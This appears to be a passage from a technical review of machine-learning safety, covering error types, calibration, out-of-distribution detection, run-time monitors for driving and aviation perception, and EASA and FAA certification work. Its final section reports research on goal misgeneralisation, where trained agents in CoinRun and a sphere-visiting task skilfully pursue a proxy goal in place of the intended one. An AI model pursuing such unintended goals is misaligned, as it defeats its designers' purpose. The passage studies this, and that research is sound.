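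- **Covariate shift:** p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x), but p_S(y|x) = p_T(y|x). The inputs change and the right answer for each input does not. Fog alters the images, but a pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian.
- **Label shift:** p_S(y) ≠ p_T(y), but p_S(x|y) = p_T(x|y). Some answers become more common, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Pneumonia, for instance, is more common in winter.
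- **Out-of-distribution (OOD) samples:** the input has no meaningful content in common with the training data. If a model knows only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, every label it can give to a horse is wrong.

Label shift can make a model's probabilities wrong even though no image looks unusual. Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia in summer and 10% in winter. An X-ray that indicates a 20% probability of pneumonia in summer indicates 58% in winter, because the odds of pneumonia before seeing the X-ray are 5.4 times higher.

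Adversarial error is a wrong answer that results from a small, deliberate change δ to the input:

h(x + δ) ≠ y, where no element of δ exceeds ε.

Mohseni and colleagues recommend measuring it with several strong and varied attacks.

The taxonomy sorts techniques by strategy. Its main techniques can also be arranged by the type of error they address:

| Error | Inherently safe design | Performance and robustness | Run-time detection |
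|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Searches for confident mistakes in unseen data | Larger networks, corrected labels, extra weight on hard examples | Calibration and uncertainty estimates |
| Distributional | Proofs that an answer withstands changes in brightness or contrast | Altered or synthetic images, training data from several environments | OOD detection |
| Adversarial | Proofs of local robustness | Adversarial training | Detectors for manipulated inputs |

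A remedy for one kind of error may not help with another. Mohseni and colleagues cite evidence that the training methods that work best against one kind of distribution shift can make a model less robust to others. They recommend combining different strategies, since no single technique guarantees an error-free model in an open environment.

The taxonomy covers only the model's dependability, narrowly defined as a low error rate, and not the safety of the system around it. Its definitions also assume that the labels are correct, so a model that competently pursues the wrong goal has no error if its labels reflect that goal.

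### Concerns and insufficiencies

Engineers at Bosch had started from the causes of errors. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) listed nine "safety concerns" about networks that interpret camera images and other sensor data. A concern can lead to a functional insufficiency, which produces an error when a triggering event occurs. For example, a network trained on data without wheelchair users has an insufficiency that stays hidden until a wheelchair user crosses the road.

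Several of the nine concerns correspond to Mohseni and colleagues' error types, such as data that misrepresent the real world, change over time, and brittleness. Three are different because they can make the evidence about a model misleading:

- The test data may be too similar to the training data, for example if both include neighbouring frames of one video. Developers may also use the same test set so often that they end up optimising the network for it.
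- People may have labelled the images badly, which affects both the training and the test results.
- The performance measures may ignore safety. For a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, a pedestrian 500 metres away is a minute's drive ahead, but the usual measures count missing that person the same as missing someone directly in front of the car.

Willers and colleagues expected the usual measures to make networks look less safe than they are. The same measures can also make a network look safer than it is, if it misses few pedestrians but most of the ones it misses are close to the vehicle.

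Rare dangerous situations are a separate concern and are hard to test for. If developers deliberately add them to a test set, the set no longer follows the real distribution and may give a poor estimate of the error rate in operation. A separate test set avoids this, but developers still have to guess which scenes will be unusual for the network. The network responds to patterns of pixels, so a scene that looks ordinary to a person may be difficult for it.

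*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) extends the earlier work to fourteen concerns in four groups: the open world, the data, the properties of networks, and the evaluation of networks. The list is meant to help developers specify which concerns their safety method addresses and to what extent.

*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) surveys safety methods. It was part of KI Absicherung, a German project on making AI in cars safe, and its 41 authors came from carmakers, suppliers and research institutes. They call a method a safety mechanism if it feasibly addresses at least one safety concern, and they group these mechanisms by the insufficiency they target, such as overconfidence. They also cover ways to shrink a network to run fast enough in a car, which Mohseni and colleagues left out. Because most mechanisms target a single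 insufficiency, Houben and colleagues expect that the safety argument for a complex system will usually need several mechanisms.

### Calibration and uncertainty

A run-time monitor needs a signal that rises when the model is likely to be wrong. The easiest one to obtain is the model's own confidence. A classification network computes a score z for each label, and the softmax function converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

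pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T).

The temperature T is normally 1. A model is well calibrated if it is right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 90%. Deep networks tend to be overconfident.

Temperature scaling corrects this after training by raising T. For example, if the scores are 6 for "pedestrian", 3 for "cyclist" and 0 for "background", the confidence in "pedestrian" is 95% at T = 1 and 79% at T = 2. If the network is right in 79% of such cases, T = 2 gives the correct confidence. Raising T doesn't change the ranking of the labels, so the predicted label stays the same.

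Developers choose T using examples kept out of training, and the result may not hold for inputs unlike them. In networks with ReLU functions, confidence can come arbitrarily close to 100% as inputs move away from the training data, because the network eventually becomes linear in any fixed direction and the gaps between its scores can keep growing. If the scores in the example double to 12, 6 and 0, the confidence at T = 1 is 99.8%. At T = 2 it is back to 95%, even though the input may be nothing like a pedestrian.

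Uncertainty estimation is meant to measure how far a prediction can be trusted. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, for instance when motion blur hides what an object is. Epistemic uncertainty, which Varshney wanted to reduce, comes from what the model has not learned. Developers can estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks and comparing their predictions, or by using Monte Carlo dropout, which needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. In Monte Carlo dropout, developers also leave it on in operation and run each image through the network many times. Confidence in "pedestrian" that stays near 90% across these runs shows that the predictions are consistent, but if it ranges from 20% to 90%, the monitor should raise an alarm.

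Running a network repeatedly to estimate its uncertainty takes a lot of computation. Mohseni and colleagues cite an implementation for PilotNet, a network that steers a car, which needed 128 passes per estimate. At ten images a second, that would be 1,280 passes a second. They had tried a method that takes less computation, in which a second network learned to predict the steering network's errors. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) concluded that methods with provably accurate estimates are too slow for real-time use, and that the faster approximations are either still too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

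### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

OOD detectors look for inputs that do not resemble the training data. Distance-based detectors compare the neuron values z that an input produces in some layer with their average μ over the training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance d, which takes into account how much the values normally vary:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training values. If two neurons vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, a departure of 5 from the average adds only 0.25 to d² for the first neuron but 25 for the second.

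Classification-based detectors use the network's outputs. Mohseni and colleagues add "reject" classes to the network and train them on unlabelled images that belong to none of the normal classes. They report that the network also rejected kinds of outlier absent from training. Density-based detectors use a generative model to estimate how probable an input is, or measure how well the model can reconstruct it. SMIRK's safety cage uses reconstruction. Later studies cast doubt on the probability estimates for images, partly because the estimates depend on how complex an image is.

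All these detectors do much worse on near-OOD inputs, which look like the training data but show something else. For a pedestrian detector, an example might be a shop mannequin on the pavement. Houben and colleagues also found that most of the research was about classifying whole images. A car has to locate several objects in one image, and they considered it an open question whether the most promising detectors would work well for that.

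Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector could miss a model's errors and flag correct predictions, because a network may recognise a pedestrian in weather absent from its training data and miss one in an image that closely resembles that data. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge monitors by whether they catch the model's errors. In an earlier benchmark by Ferreira, most OOD-based monitors produced many false alarms and missed many errors when tested this way.

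### How many alarms are real?

A monitor usually computes a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of valid inputs, which means a false alarm on the other 5%. Suppose that a monitor with this threshold catches 95% of errors, better than many real ones, and that the model errs on 1% of inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs:

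| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is wrong | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Model is right | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

Undetected errors fall from 1% of inputs to 0.05%, a twentyfold improvement. But 5.9% of inputs raise an alarm, and only 950 of the 5,900 alarms, about 16%, are real. In general, if p is the model's error rate, r the share of errors that the monitor catches and f its false alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

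rp / [rp + f(1 − p)].

A better model makes this share smaller. If the model errs on only 0.1% of inputs, fewer than 2% of the alarms are real.

If a car processed ten images a second, like SMIRK, and braked on each alarm, it would brake every 1.7 seconds on average, assuming the alarms were independent. The car would be unusable, and ghost braking is itself a hazard. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%. To limit ghost braking to once in 100 hours of driving, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in 3.6 million images, a rate 180,000 times lower than 5%. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more errors.

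The car could also wait for three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, they would then trigger the brakes about once every 14 minutes. In practice, false alarms cluster. Low sun, for example, affects every image until the car turns. Waiting for two more images also takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 70 kilometres an hour travels almost four metres. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was a similar trade-off.

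### Monitors in simulated driving

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed to measure what a monitor does for the system as a whole. They score the system's safety, S, and its progress with its task, M, and average both over the situations it may meet:

- Safety gain = S(model with monitor) − S(model alone)
- Residual hazard = S(perfect model) − S(model with monitor)
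- Availability cost = M(model alone) − M(model with monitor)

Guerin and colleagues tried this on a simulated car whose neural network detects pedestrians. In each run, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if detections are inconsistent from one frame to the next. They ran the scenario 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sensor faults.

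The monitor did well on individual images, catching about three quarters of those with detection errors and raising false alarms on only 6.5% of all images. It did much worse when judged by the outcome of each run. Without the monitor, 15% of the runs ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented half of these. It also reduced the car's availability by 80%, because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. A real car could drive on after braking, so this figure overstates the loss of availability. The simulated car also stopped instantly, so the monitor would probably be less effective on a road.

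A second experiment used small photographs, some with altered brightness, and a network that got about a third of them wrong. One monitor checked for unusual neuron values inside the network. Guerin and colleagues found that it flagged 23% of the network's errors and 23% of its correct answers, so an alarm did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Another monitor, which was much better at detecting altered brightness, flagged 57% of the errors but also 45% of the correct answers. Guerin and colleagues had chosen simple monitors to demonstrate their measures, so other designs might do better.

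False alarms can also make a system less safe. In a third experiment, a drone had to choose an emergency landing place, and a monitor rejected candidates that appeared to include a road or a building. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged on each candidate separately, but only about a third when judged by where the drone would land. If the monitor wrongly rejects a safe place, there may be no other, and the drone then opens a parachute wherever it is.

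Ferreira and colleagues report a more favourable result. They describe an aircraft taxiing system that combined several monitors and, in simulated tests, prevented every case in which the network would have steered the aircraft off the runway. This result and the less favourable ones come from different systems, and none comes from a car in traffic. Ferreira and Guerin also contributed to most of the critical work cited here, including the 2024 survey, so those papers do not independently confirm one another.

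### After the alarm

Most monitoring research covers how to detect errors but not how the system should respond to them. Unlike the earlier surveys, Ferreira and colleagues' survey is organised around the decisions an engineer has to make: which threats to consider, what the monitor must guarantee, how it detects errors, how the system responds, and how to evaluate the result.

The usual responses are to brake or to hand control to a person. A sudden stop can be dangerous on a motorway, and a driver may not have time to react. Switching to simpler software works for some control tasks, but a car that relies on cameras would need a fallback that recognises pedestrians without machine learning, which is hard to design. A milder response is to use another sensor or a less specific label. For example, if a network cannot distinguish a car from a truck, the system could continue with "vehicle",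 which may be enough for keeping its distance.

Engineers could also use the hazard analysis to decide which errors should trigger an alarm. A car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour does not need to brake if its perception system misses a pedestrian 500 metres ahead, but it does if the pedestrian is 10 metres ahead. Ferreira and colleagues found that researchers had not explored this approach for monitors of learned models. To certify a perception system together with its monitor, engineers would have to establish how perception errors affect the safety of the entire system, which the survey lists as an unsolved problem.

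## Design assurance for neural networks in aviation, 2020–2026

In July 2019, EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that develops camera-based flight control software, began to work out what a company would have to show before an aircraft could rely on a neural network. They published their first report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), in March 2020. A second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, addressed questions the first had left open. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of both projects.

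The first project's example was landing guidance, in which a camera helps an aircraft find the runway. The second used a camera to detect nearby aircraft. Both are perception tasks, like pedestrian detection in cars. Daedalean was developing products for both, so it had an interest in a process that its own networks could pass. A disclaimer in the second report rules out any expectation of future approval, so EASA's name on the reports does not commit the agency to anything.

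### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Developers of ordinary aircraft software show that every line of code traces back to a requirement. EASA argued that for machine learning, the effort should shift to the data and the learning process (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021). EASA sees the main difficulty as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on data it has never seen.

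EASA named the new discipline learning assurance. Its definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues reproduce, covers the planned and systematic actions used to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process and that the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalises sufficiently and is robust.

The W-shaped process arranges these actions in order. For a network that marks the corners of a runway in an image, the steps would be:

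1. Requirements management: engineers derive the network's requirements from those of the landing system, such as how far a marked corner may lie from the true one and in what weather.
2. Data management: they collect, label and process images, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Learning process management: before training, they choose the performance measures, the candidate network designs, the rule for selecting among them, and the computers and software for training.
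4. Model training: they train the candidates, compare them on the validation set and repeat until they have a best one.
5. Learning process verification: they evaluate this single model on the test set, estimate how well it generalises and pass its failures on to the safety assessment.
6. Model implementation: they convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Inference model verification and integration: they check that the converted model is fast enough, fits in memory and still performs as required.
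8. Independent data and learning verification: a further check returns to the data and confirms that developers used them correctly and that they match the requirements.
9. Requirements verification: engineers test the landing system against the requirements they started from.

The W-shaped process joins two Vs, with training at the bottom of the first and implementation at the bottom of the second. Its first and last steps belong to conventional system development, so it fits inside the process aircraft makers already follow.

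Much of the first V resembles the lifecycle that Ashmore and colleagues surveyed a year earlier. The second V deals with a problem that their survey treated more briefly. Developers often round a network's weights, for example from 32 bits to 8, so that it can run on a small computer. The rounded network gives slightly different outputs, so strictly speaking it is not the model that passed the test in step 5. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after this conversion. Developers can repeat the test on the aircraft's own hardware, or show that the conversion changes the outputs by no more than a small amount. The hardware also raises other problems, and an appendix to the second report examines the use of graphics processors in aircraft.

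### A bound for one model

In step 5, developers try to give the guarantee that EASA asked for. They know the model's error rate on the test set and want to know how far the true error could be from it. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap, and a generalisation bound is a limit on this gap that holds with a stated probability.

For a fixed model h, Hoeffding's inequality gives such a limit. If R(h) is the true error, R̂(h) the share of errors on n test examples and ε the largest gap that developers will accept, then

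Pr[ |R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε ] ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

The inequality requires only that the test examples be independent of each other and of the training, and that they come from the same distribution as the data the model will process in use. It applies to networks of any size or design and to tasks of any difficulty.

Let δ be the acceptable probability that the bound is wrong. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

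n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Suppose developers want a gap of at most 0.01, with only one chance in a million that the bound fails. Then ln(2/δ) is about 14.5, and n is 14.5 / 0.0002, or about 72,500 examples. Raising the confidence further adds relatively few examples, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Shrinking the gap adds far more, because ε is squared. A gap of 0.0001, a hundred times smaller, takes ten thousand times as many examples, about 725 million.

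Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true error rate, so it requires more test examples than necessary when errors are very rare. Learned models seldom make no mistakes on a test set, but if one did, the reasoning behind the rule of three would support an error rate below 0.0001 with about 138,000 examples, at the same one-in-a-million risk.

Collecting independent examples is harder than collecting the required number, because successive images of a runway are nearly identical. If developers count each approach as one example, a test aircraft that flies 20 approaches a day would need ten years to collect enough.

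### Why the choice of model loosens the bound

The calculation applies to a model that developers chose before they looked at the test set. If they try 100 models on the test set and keep the best, each model's chance of a misleadingly good result adds to the total, so the risk that the bound fails for the chosen model may be as high as one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. To restore the original confidence, they have to replace ln(2/δ) with ln(2M/δ), where M is the number of models, and collect about 95,600 examples. Cima and colleagues correct the first report on this point. They explain that developers should compare candidates in step 4, without the test set, and that testing several models on it without careful control could invalidate the guarantee. Willers and colleagues had listed the same practice among their safety concerns for cars.

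Developers would save a lot of data if they could use the training examples as evidence too. But training selects the weights because they do well on exactly those examples. A bound based on them has to hold for every network that training could have produced. With W weights of 32 bits each, there are 2^(32W) possible networks, and the same formula gives:

| What the bound covers | Examples for a gap of 0.01 | Examples for a gap of 0.0001 |
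|---|---|---|
| One model, chosen in advance | 72,500 | 725 million |
| The best of 100 models | 95,600 | 956 million |
| Any network with 13,000 weights, like those of ACAS Xu | 1.4 billion | 14 trillion |
| Any network with 7.5 million weights, like SMIRK's | 830 billion | 8,300 trillion |

Learning theorists can bound a network's generalization error more tightly than by counting every setting of its weights. For instance, they can count the different ways a type of network can label a set of examples. For large networks, these bounds are usually still too loose to use, so a separate test set is the practical choice, provided that developers look at it only once.

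### From images to flights

Even the bound for 725 million examples is far from what aviation requires. If the model made no errors in the test and the gap is at most 0.0001, the true error rate could still be one image in 10,000. At ten images a second, the model could get 3.6 images wrong an hour, while the target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

The rest of the system has to make up the difference. In the traffic detection example, conventional software tracks objects from image to image, so that the system doesn't lose an approaching aircraft after one missed detection. Cima and colleagues examine how the safety assessment could account for such filtering and tracking, together with estimates of the network's uncertainty. But missed detections tend to cluster, and a tracker can't follow an aircraft through a long run of them.

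The bound also fails when operating data differ from the test distribution. Cima and colleagues therefore treat out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a prerequisite for any guarantee on unseen data. OOD detection is a weak basis for guarantees on camera data because many detectors miss errors and raise false alarms.

Formal verification does not depend on test samples. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* investigated where it could be used in learning assurance, with an emphasis on neural networks.

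### What the industry reviews found

The aerospace industry examined its standards in the same period. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research consortium, finished AFE 87, its study of machine learning, in May 2020. In April 2021, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE published a "statement of concerns". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, both groups concluded that traditional development assurance is not enough on its own.

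SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the American edition of the statement, compares the existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems with how developers build learned models. Several of its concerns, such as lost traceability and reliance on the training data, also appear in the work on ISO 26262. Another concern is connecting networks to conventional equipment. A conventional autopilot takes a position as input, but the position a network supplies is correct only with some probability, so the engineers who combine them have to allow for that uncertainty in monitoring, logging and safety analysis.

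The third review was the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, published in 2021 by a working group of DEEL, a research project on dependable and explainable learning at the Saint Exupéry institute in Toulouse, France. It covers railways and cars as well as aircraft. Cima and colleagues say its findings are compatible with their own. The agreement among these groups is strong evidence that the old standards have a gap, but it does not show that learning assurance fills it.

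### A standard that keeps slipping

The SAE and EUROCAE committee set out to fill the gap with a new standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft uses the W-shaped process and learning assurance, and also draws on the DEEL white paper and AMLAS. It adds the machine learning constituent, a unit made up of one or more models and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. Engineers assure this unit as a single item, and conventional standards still apply to everything around it.

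SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a first issue of the standard that covers only supervised learning that ends before the model enters service, and leaves out information security and human factors. The committee equates safety in machine learning with performance above set thresholds. This is close to Mohseni and colleagues' narrow sense of dependability, and it works only if the system-level requirements already account for which errors hurt people.

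The first ballot on the draft of ED-324, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* committee page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

### From concept papers to rules

EASA needed guidance before the standard was ready. In its first AI roadmap, from February 2020, it planned to publish guidance first and turn it into regulation later. It released a concept paper on the simplest applications for comment in April 2021 and published the final version that December.

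Issue 2 followed in March 2024 and runs to 283 pages. EASA describes its contents as a first set of usable objectives, but not yet definitive guidance. The agency can still apply these objectives to an individual project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which it records how the applicant must handle a new issue.

The concept papers sort applications by how much authority the AI has. At Level 1, it assists a person who makes every decision. At Level 2, which Issue 2 added, it can decide and act under human oversight. Level 3 is advanced automation with limited or no human intervention in real time. This scale is separate from the design assurance levels, which depend on how much harm a failure could cause. For example, a display that shows a pilot the runway in fog is Level 1, but an error in it could be very dangerous.

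Several objectives in Issue 2 turn steps of the W-shaped process into requirements. Applicants must define performance measures, evaluate the model on independent data, check the completeness and accuracy of the data sets, and show that converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer does not degrade it. Under Objective LM-04, they should also provide quantifiable generalisation bounds.

EASA relied partly on MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a two-year EU-funded research project, to find ways of meeting such objectives. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's notice on the final report. They looked for practical methods and tools to assess how well a model generalises, whether its data are complete and representative, and how robust the model is. MLEAP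 did not produce a single accepted calculation for LM-04. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected applicants to combine extensive testing on difficult data with theoretical analysis, such as measures of a model's complexity.

EASA published its first proposed rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025. They respond to the EU's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems EASA must build into aviation regulation. The proposal contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that a second one, planned for 2026, will fit the framework into the rules for each part of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, from 10 September 2026, describes the second proposal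 as still to come. The comment period on the first had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

Meanwhile, EASA extended its guidance well beyond the proposed rules. EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3 AI, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge instead of learning from examples.

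An unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises its opening chapters. The post reports that Level 3 systems could operate under "delegated oversight", in which an independent system monitors them instead of a human. It also describes a "net safety benefit", under which an AI system shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless a failure would be catastrophic. This would be a considerable change if it reached the final text, because certification has traditionally covered only the effects of equipment failure. The post also reports that EASA does not currently consider artificial general intelligence certifiable.

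| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | Published March 2024, not binding | Levels 1 and 2; mainly supervised learning |
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed, responses pending | Levels 1 and 2; supervised and unsupervised learning |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3 | Comments closed in August | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| Second rule proposal | Still to come on 10 September | Rules for each part of aviation |
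| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December | Supervised learning; levels C and D |

Britain is no longer an EASA member but has drawn on the same framework. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* concludes that the current certification specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately address machine learning.

### What EASA would accept first

EASA will initially accept only networks below assurance levels A and B, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report. Developers must also train them offline with supervised learning, so that the networks do not change in flight. The agency cites limited operating experience with machine learning and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. The committee behind ED-324 also stopped at level C, because its members could not agree on guidance for A and B.

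These limits exclude the uses where a neural network could cause a catastrophe. They also make it practical to collect statistical evidence. For large aeroplanes, the customary target for a failure at level C is one in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without a failure would support a claim to meet that target, and a hundred units running day and night could complete those hours in about four months. The test would still have to represent real flights, and any retraining would require repeating it from the beginning.

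EASA also refuses to lower a network's assurance level simply because the network is a small part of a larger system. An aircraft maker that wanted to rely on a safety cage, as Borg and colleagues proposed for cars, would need to justify a lower assurance level with more than the presence of other components.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025. In September 2026, EASA (2026) described its AI work to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, listing guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved product.

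### The FAA and the cruise-level adviser

The FAA started later, in about 2022. It invites companies to propose real applications under the existing rules before it writes general guidance. Where those rules don't fit, the company and the FAA agree on a method of compliance for that one case and record it in an issue paper. The FAA's 2024 roadmap recommends starting with functions of low criticality. It also reserves the first approvals for "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, as opposed to "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation.

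Collins Aerospace chose its cruise-level adviser with this policy in mind. The pilot can ignore its suggestions, and the FAA classified it at level D. Its compact neural network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs a lot of computation. Collins submitted a white paper on the network's design and operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements. As in Europe, the requirements for the network were not reduced on the grounds that it was only one part of the software.

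Darren Cofer of Collins and two co-authors describe this case in a paper and see it as proof that existing processes can certify machine learning. But the approval they describe concerns the means of compliance, which is an agreement about what evidence would be enough.

The FAA also objects that the draft ED-324 focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the model that ends up in the aircraft. It wants applicants to write requirements for measurable characteristics of the trained model and then show that the deployed system meets them. These characteristics include how closely the outputs agree with the data, the expected error and the statistical confidence in it, how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

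The FAA is asking for measurements of level D functions, where engineers can measure a great deal. This reverses aviation's usual reliance on evidence about process. At level A, engineers would still face the limit on measurement that Butler and Finelli calculated.

Having two certification routes is expensive for manufacturers, who may have to certify the same network twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects and mutual acceptance of findings under the existing aviation safety agreement between the EU and the United States. A common standard would help most, which makes the delays to ED-324 more damaging. The FAA has already studied the European W-shaped process. Daedalean says that a joint research project, which included flight tests of its landing system, examined whether the process could satisfy the FAA's intent, and that the FAA published a 140-page report on the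 project in 2022. Another American report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, along with monitoring during flight.

The Collins case is a poor guide to what a camera system would need. The Collins network imitates an existing algorithm, so its developers can compute the right answer for as many inputs as they like, and producing even 725 million test examples takes only computing time. No algorithm gives the right answer for a photograph of a runway, so people have to fly the approaches and label the images. A simulator can label its own images, but a bound based on them holds only for simulated runways.

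## Distribution shift and goal misgeneralisation, 2021–2026

The statistical bounds that aviation engineers want for neural networks no longer hold when operating conditions differ from test conditions. Engineering surveys, such as the one by Mohseni and colleagues, describe the result as a higher error rate, measured against correct labels.

In 2021 and 2022, alignment researchers described a different failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system remains skilful in new conditions but uses its skill for something its designers did not want. They demonstrated it in simple video games.

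### Two definitions

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that learn to choose actions by trying to earn reward. They say goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". They call the training reward, R, the intended objective, and the reward the agent appears to pursue, R′, the behavioural objective.

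To test whether behaviour is capable, they compare two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. It may be an agent, whose actions serve some reward function R, or a "device", which follows a fixed rule d that serves none:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) p(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) p(d).

The probability p_agent(τ) sums over all candidate reward functions, and p_device(τ) sums over all candidate rules. Goal misgeneralisation requires low reward and, on average, p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ). Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on programmed paths in a small grid. The method gave a 99.99% probability of an agent for paths that led to the goal's former location, and 7% for paths that were mostly random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

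*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition meant for any learning system. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt, makes it perform the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal. The model need not contain any representation of a goal. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, Shah, Varma and colleagues treat cases where the model could not achieve the intended goal in the new setting as failures of capability rather than goal misgeneralisation.

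### The CoinRun experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for measuring how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts on the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin on the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dealt competently with the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

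Researchers could miss this failure if they looked only at the success rate. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. But a program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

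Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides the agent's training. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin did not significantly change them. The agent might therefore have learned to go to the end wall rather than simply to move right, so the researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through every time, although the critic gave its highest estimates just in front of it. The two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin despite being trained together.

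Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer, and raising that share reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that training with coins spread over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

### Capability failure and goal failure

Shah and colleagues also found the problem in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from one episode to the next. It earns a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. Two changes to this task produced two kinds of failure:

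| | Capability failure | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Change | The agent's view is upside down | The bot always goes to a wrong sphere |
| Behaviour | The agent gets stuck near the top of the map | It follows the bot skilfully around the obstacles |
| Consequence | It achieves little | It collects penalties and does far worse than random movement |

The agent could observe its penalties, so it had the information it needed to stop following the bot.

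Better general skills reduce capability failures but can make goal failures worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a system that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the consequences of actions and one that scores them. If the scores are biased, better predictions make the system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

### Why training data cannot decide

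Let R be a reward for getting the coin and R′ a reward for reaching the right-hand end. If the coin is always at that end, the two rewards are equal at every step of every training episode. The training program adjusts the weights using only the observations, actions and rewards. If developers replaced R with R′, every number in the calculation would stay the same, and so would the finished network. For any policy π, meaning any way of choosing actions, the expected total reward on the training levels is

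V_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] = E[Σ γᵗ R′(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] = V_R′(π),

where s stands for states, a for actions, t for the time step, and γ for a factor that gives later rewards less weight. No policy can score better on one goal than on the other.

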